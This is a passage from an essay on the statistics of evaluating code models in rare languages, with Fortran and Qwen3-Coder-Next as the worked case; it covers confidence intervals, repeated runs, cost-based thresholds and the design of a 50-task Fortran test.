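The result for 30 passes is 46 to 72%. Other results on 50 tasks are about as imprecise, except near the extremes:

| Passes out of 50 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 11 to 33% |
| 25 | 50% | 37 to 63% |
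| 30 | 60% | 46 to 72% |
| 40 | 80% | 67 to 89% |
| 45 | 90% | 79 to 96% |
| 50 | 100% | 93 to 100% |

A model that passes none of the 50 tasks may still be able to write the language. Its true pass rate could be near 6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 about once in 22 tests.

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many tasks. By the usual formula, when the true rate is near 50%, a margin of ten points requires 97 tasks and a margin of five points requires about 385. Few rare languages have 385 good tasks, so small differences between models in those languages usually mean little.

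### Why ten runs of 50 tasks are not 500 tasks

Testers often run the same tasks several times and pool the results. This makes the score steadier but reduces the uncertainty much less than you might expect from the number of runs.

If a model always solves 30 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 20, ten runs produce 300 passes in 500 attempts. Entering those numbers into the formula gives an interval of 56 to 64%. The right interval is still 46 to 72%, because the last nine runs added no information about how the model would do on different tasks.

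Most models are less predictable than that, so repeats help somewhat. If B is the variation between tasks, W the variation between runs of the same task, and k the number of runs, then

variance of the score = (B + W/k) / n

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the variation between runs. On Longtail-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.8% of the tasks in all three attempts and 10.9% in none, which implies that about two thirds of the variation was between tasks. With the same split and a score of 60%, ten runs of 50 tasks, or 500 attempts, would be as precise as a single run of about 71 tasks.

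A published score can easily look more precise than it is when it counts repeated runs of the same tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on work with Rails, a framework for building websites in Ruby. It reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, but those were three runs of each of 21 tasks. The confidence interval is 83 to 97% if the runs are treated as 63 separate tasks, and 73 to 98% if the repeats added no information. The correct interval is somewhere between these two.

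The plus-or-minus figures in *Multi-LCB* show how much a model's score varied between ten runs on the same problems, not how much it would vary with new problems. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, they range from 1.8 to 3.3 points, depending on the language.

Tasks can also overlap in what they test. A model that has trouble with the Caddy web server's code, for instance, may fail many of the Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual for that reason alone. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions and found that, in small benchmarks, even the standard correction for grouping failed to produce reliable intervals.

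### What score is good enough

No single pass rate can define "supported", because the rate depends on how hard the tasks are. The smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passed 68% of the Fortran tasks in *McEval*, but *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 6% on Fortran versions of programming-contest problems. With a 50% threshold, the model would support Fortran according to the first result but not the second.

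A user can instead work out a threshold from the cost of errors. If a working program saves an amount of time B and a failed one wastes an amount C, the model saves time on average when its pass rate p satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

If a Fortran programmer gains 20 minutes from a good function and loses ten minutes spotting and discarding a bad one, the model breaks even on time at a pass rate of 10/30, or 33%. For someone who can't read Fortran, gains the same 20 minutes, and later spends four hours tracing each wrong result, the threshold is 240/260, or 92%. The lower end of the score's confidence interval should clear the threshold, not just the score. In a test of 50 tasks, the programmer would need 24 passes and the other user would need all 50.

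Another way is to give the model the same tasks in a language the user already knows it handles well enough, usually Python. Giagnorio and colleagues used better-known languages as a baseline for Gleam and MoonBit. If a model passes 45 tasks in Python and 41 in Fortran, most of its Fortran failures probably have more to do with the tasks than with the language. A very low Python score would suggest faulty tasks or a faulty harness. The comparison works only for tasks that make sense in both languages, so it leaves out much of what is particular to Fortran.

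A third approach is to consider which errors would go unnoticed. A compiler rejects some bad programs automatically, so a program that compiles but gives a wrong answer is more dangerous. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, 73.8% of the programs written by a model trained on COBOL compiled and 44.7% passed the tests. About four in ten of the programs that compiled were wrong. Someone whose only check was compilation would accept all of those, so the share of compiled programs that are correct matters more to them than pass@1.

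Which mistakes a compiler catches also depends on how people use the language. Unless a Fortran program contains the line `implicit none`, the compiler treats a misspelled variable name as a new variable. The program then compiles and can produce the wrong number without reporting an error.

### Fortran and Qwen3-Coder-Next

Qwen's list of 358 languages, which applies to Qwen3-Coder-Next, includes FORTRAN. Suppose a physicist wants to use this model to write and change numerical code in FORTRAN. The model must at least write functions that work, and preferably also change existing projects successfully.

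The developer's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* has no Fortran score, and its combined scores provide little indirect evidence of Fortran support. According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, MultiPL-E doesn't support Fortran, so the model's MultiPL-E average almost certainly excludes it. SWE-bench Multilingual and Aider Polyglot don't include Fortran either.

Other testers have published Fortran scores, but for other models:

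| Model | Hand-written short tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 80% | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, smaller version | 68% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | – |
| CodeQwen-2.5-Chat 7B | 56% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | – | 1% |

The short tasks are the 50 or so in *McEval*. With so few tasks, the older Qwen model's score of 56% has a confidence interval of about 42 to 69%, which overlaps with GPT-4o's.

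The contest problems are harder, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had the models answer without first reasoning at length. Sonnet 4 scored 12% when it could reason. Qwen 3 32B scored 22% in Lua and 26% in Julia on the same 499 problems, so difficulty doesn't explain everything, and Fortran seems to have been a particular weakness.

The researchers partly fixed the weakness by training Qwen 3 8B on other contest problems and rewarding it only when its Fortran programs passed the tests. Its score rose from 0% to 17%. The Qwen team trained its newer model on tasks with tests in several languages, but didn't state in the technical report whether Fortran was one of them.

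There is little evidence from users. In the Fortran forum thread *fortbench*, krystophny presents a benchmark for coding agents. He or she found the larger Qwen models "barely usable" on benchmarks but had not yet tried them on practical work. Another user reports that a Qwen 3.5 model couldn't fix a simple Fortran problem in one agent program but worked very well as a chat assistant. These are different models from Qwen3-Coder-Next, and two people's impressions are weak evidence even about the models they tried.

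Newer benchmarks fill only part of the gap. In conference slides, Cerfacs (2026), a French research centre for scientific computing, notes that there is no broad evaluation designed primarily for Fortran. *f2x50* (2026) contains 50 Fortran projects, but it tests whether a model can translate them into another language. A model could do well at that without writing any Fortran, for example by translating the projects into Python.

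The evidence for Qwen3-Coder-Next in Fortran is therefore grade 2. On short tasks, models generally score 5 to 45 points lower in established languages than in Python. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 86.56% on a Python benchmark, which suggests a Fortran score between 42% and 82%. The physicist can reasonably expect some working functions but has no good basis for trusting the model with a whole project.

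Switching to a newer model wouldn't automatically improve the grade. OpenAI had Fortran in mind when it built MultiLangBench, and GPT-6 Astra's high average on that benchmark is encouraging, but without a separate Fortran score, this evidence is also grade 2.

### A 50-task Fortran test

The most useful missing evidence is a Fortran score for this model on work like the physicist's. *f2x50* lists modules, array conventions, global state, numerical tolerances and varied build practices as the features that make scientific Fortran distinctive. A small test can cover most of these.

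| Kind of task | Number | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Short functions, also set in Python | 15 | Basic syntax, and the gap between the two languages |
| Arrays and numerical methods | 12 | Array bounds, slices, precision |
| Modules and user-defined types | 8 | Code spread over several files |
| Reading and writing data files | 7 | Fortran's rules for formatted input and output |
| Changes to old code | 8 | Shared global variables and older layouts |

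An array task can reveal a Fortran indexing mistake that a short Python puzzle wouldn't. The task might supply a module that stores a temperature grid as `t(0:nx+1, 0:ny+1)`, with fixed boundary values around the edge, and ask for the average of the interior. The right slice is `t(1:nx, 1:ny)`. Fortran arrays normally start at 1, so a model might treat index 1 as the boundary and write `t(2:nx+1, 2:ny+1)`. That compiles and stays within the array, but it includes boundary values and gives the wrong average.

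The test then takes seven steps:

1. Fix the compiler, its version and its settings. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026) describes a Fortran library that compiles with the GCC and Intel compilers but not with Fujitsu's or Cray's, because its code doesn't follow the language standard. A reasonable choice is `gfortran -std=f2018 -Wall -fcheck=all`, which enforces the 2018 standard and catches many array errors when the program runs. The old code will need looser settings.
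2. Write a correct solution for each task and confirm that it passes in the harness. Accept small rounding differences, because two correct programs can differ in the last few digits.
3. Keep the tasks off the internet, and base some of them on the user's own code if its owner allows that.
4. Try the harness on a model with a known score. The smaller DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is openly available and scored 68% on the Fortran tasks in *McEval*. If it scores 10% on those tasks in the new harness, the harness is probably at fault.
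5. Choose the threshold before seeing any results.
6. Run each task once, with the prompt, documentation and tools that the physicist would really use. Set limits on running time and output, because a faulty program can run forever or, as Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues warn, print tens of gigabytes of text.
7. Sort the failures into programs that didn't compile, crashed, ran out of time or gave wrong answers, and read at least ten of them.

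If most failures are syntax errors, it is worth running the test again with advice in the prompt. *Agnostics* describes a quick way to write this advice. The researchers showed another model a batch of faulty Fortran programs and asked it to summarize the mistakes in 10 to 20 sentences. The tester should take the faulty programs from practice tasks that are not in the test, or the advice may give away answers.

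A result of 30 out of 50 would raise the evidence to grade 3 and exceed the 33% threshold for a programmer who checks every function. It wouldn't show that the model can work on a large simulation code. To test that, the physicist could take ten past changes from the project's history, restore the code as it was before each one, and ask the model to make the change. Ten tasks are too few for a useful percentage, but enough to reveal common problems, such as a build that the agent can't run.

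Someone with less time could write 20 tasks. A score of 60% would then have an interval of 39 to 78%, which is enough to rule out a nearly useless model but not to choose between two decent ones.

### What a developer could publish instead of a count

Developers could save their users much of this work with a short statement. Here is one for an imaginary model, with invented figures:

> We trained Model X 2.1 on code in 265 programming languages, and the attached table gives the amount for each. We tested 40 of these languages on the same 100 short tasks and nine on repairs to real projects. We have not tested the other 225. We publish every score, prompt and compiler version. In Fortran, the model passed 61 of 100 tasks (95% interval: 51 to 70%) without documentation or a compiler to consult. Of its 39 failures, 14 compiled but gave wrong answers.

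A Fortran programmer could use this to decide whether to try the model. It would also be useful to a Forth programmer, who would learn that nobody at the company has checked whether the model supports Forth.

The cost of running the model is a weak reason for developers not to test so many languages. In the Rails tests, 63 runs cost a total of 91 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and $49 with Grok 4.6 (Ruby on Rails, 2026). At those rates, running 50 tasks in each of 265 languages would cost between about $190 and $10,300. Short tasks should cost less, because the Rails runs involved changing a working application.

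People's time is the larger expense, but developers can reuse one set of tasks and tests for every language by adopting *Multi-LCB*'s text-based format. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that adding Fortran to an existing system of this kind took less than an hour. At an hour each, adding 265 languages would take one person just under seven working weeks.

The real figure would be higher. Some languages on Qwen's list lack a free compiler that runs from the command line, and LabVIEW programs are diagrams rather than text. Shared tasks would also miss errors like the one with the temperature grid. Testing each language in depth requires people who know it, and no company is likely to pay for that in all 265 languages. So the objection is reasonable against testing every language thoroughly, but not against giving most of them a basic score and marking the rest "not tested".
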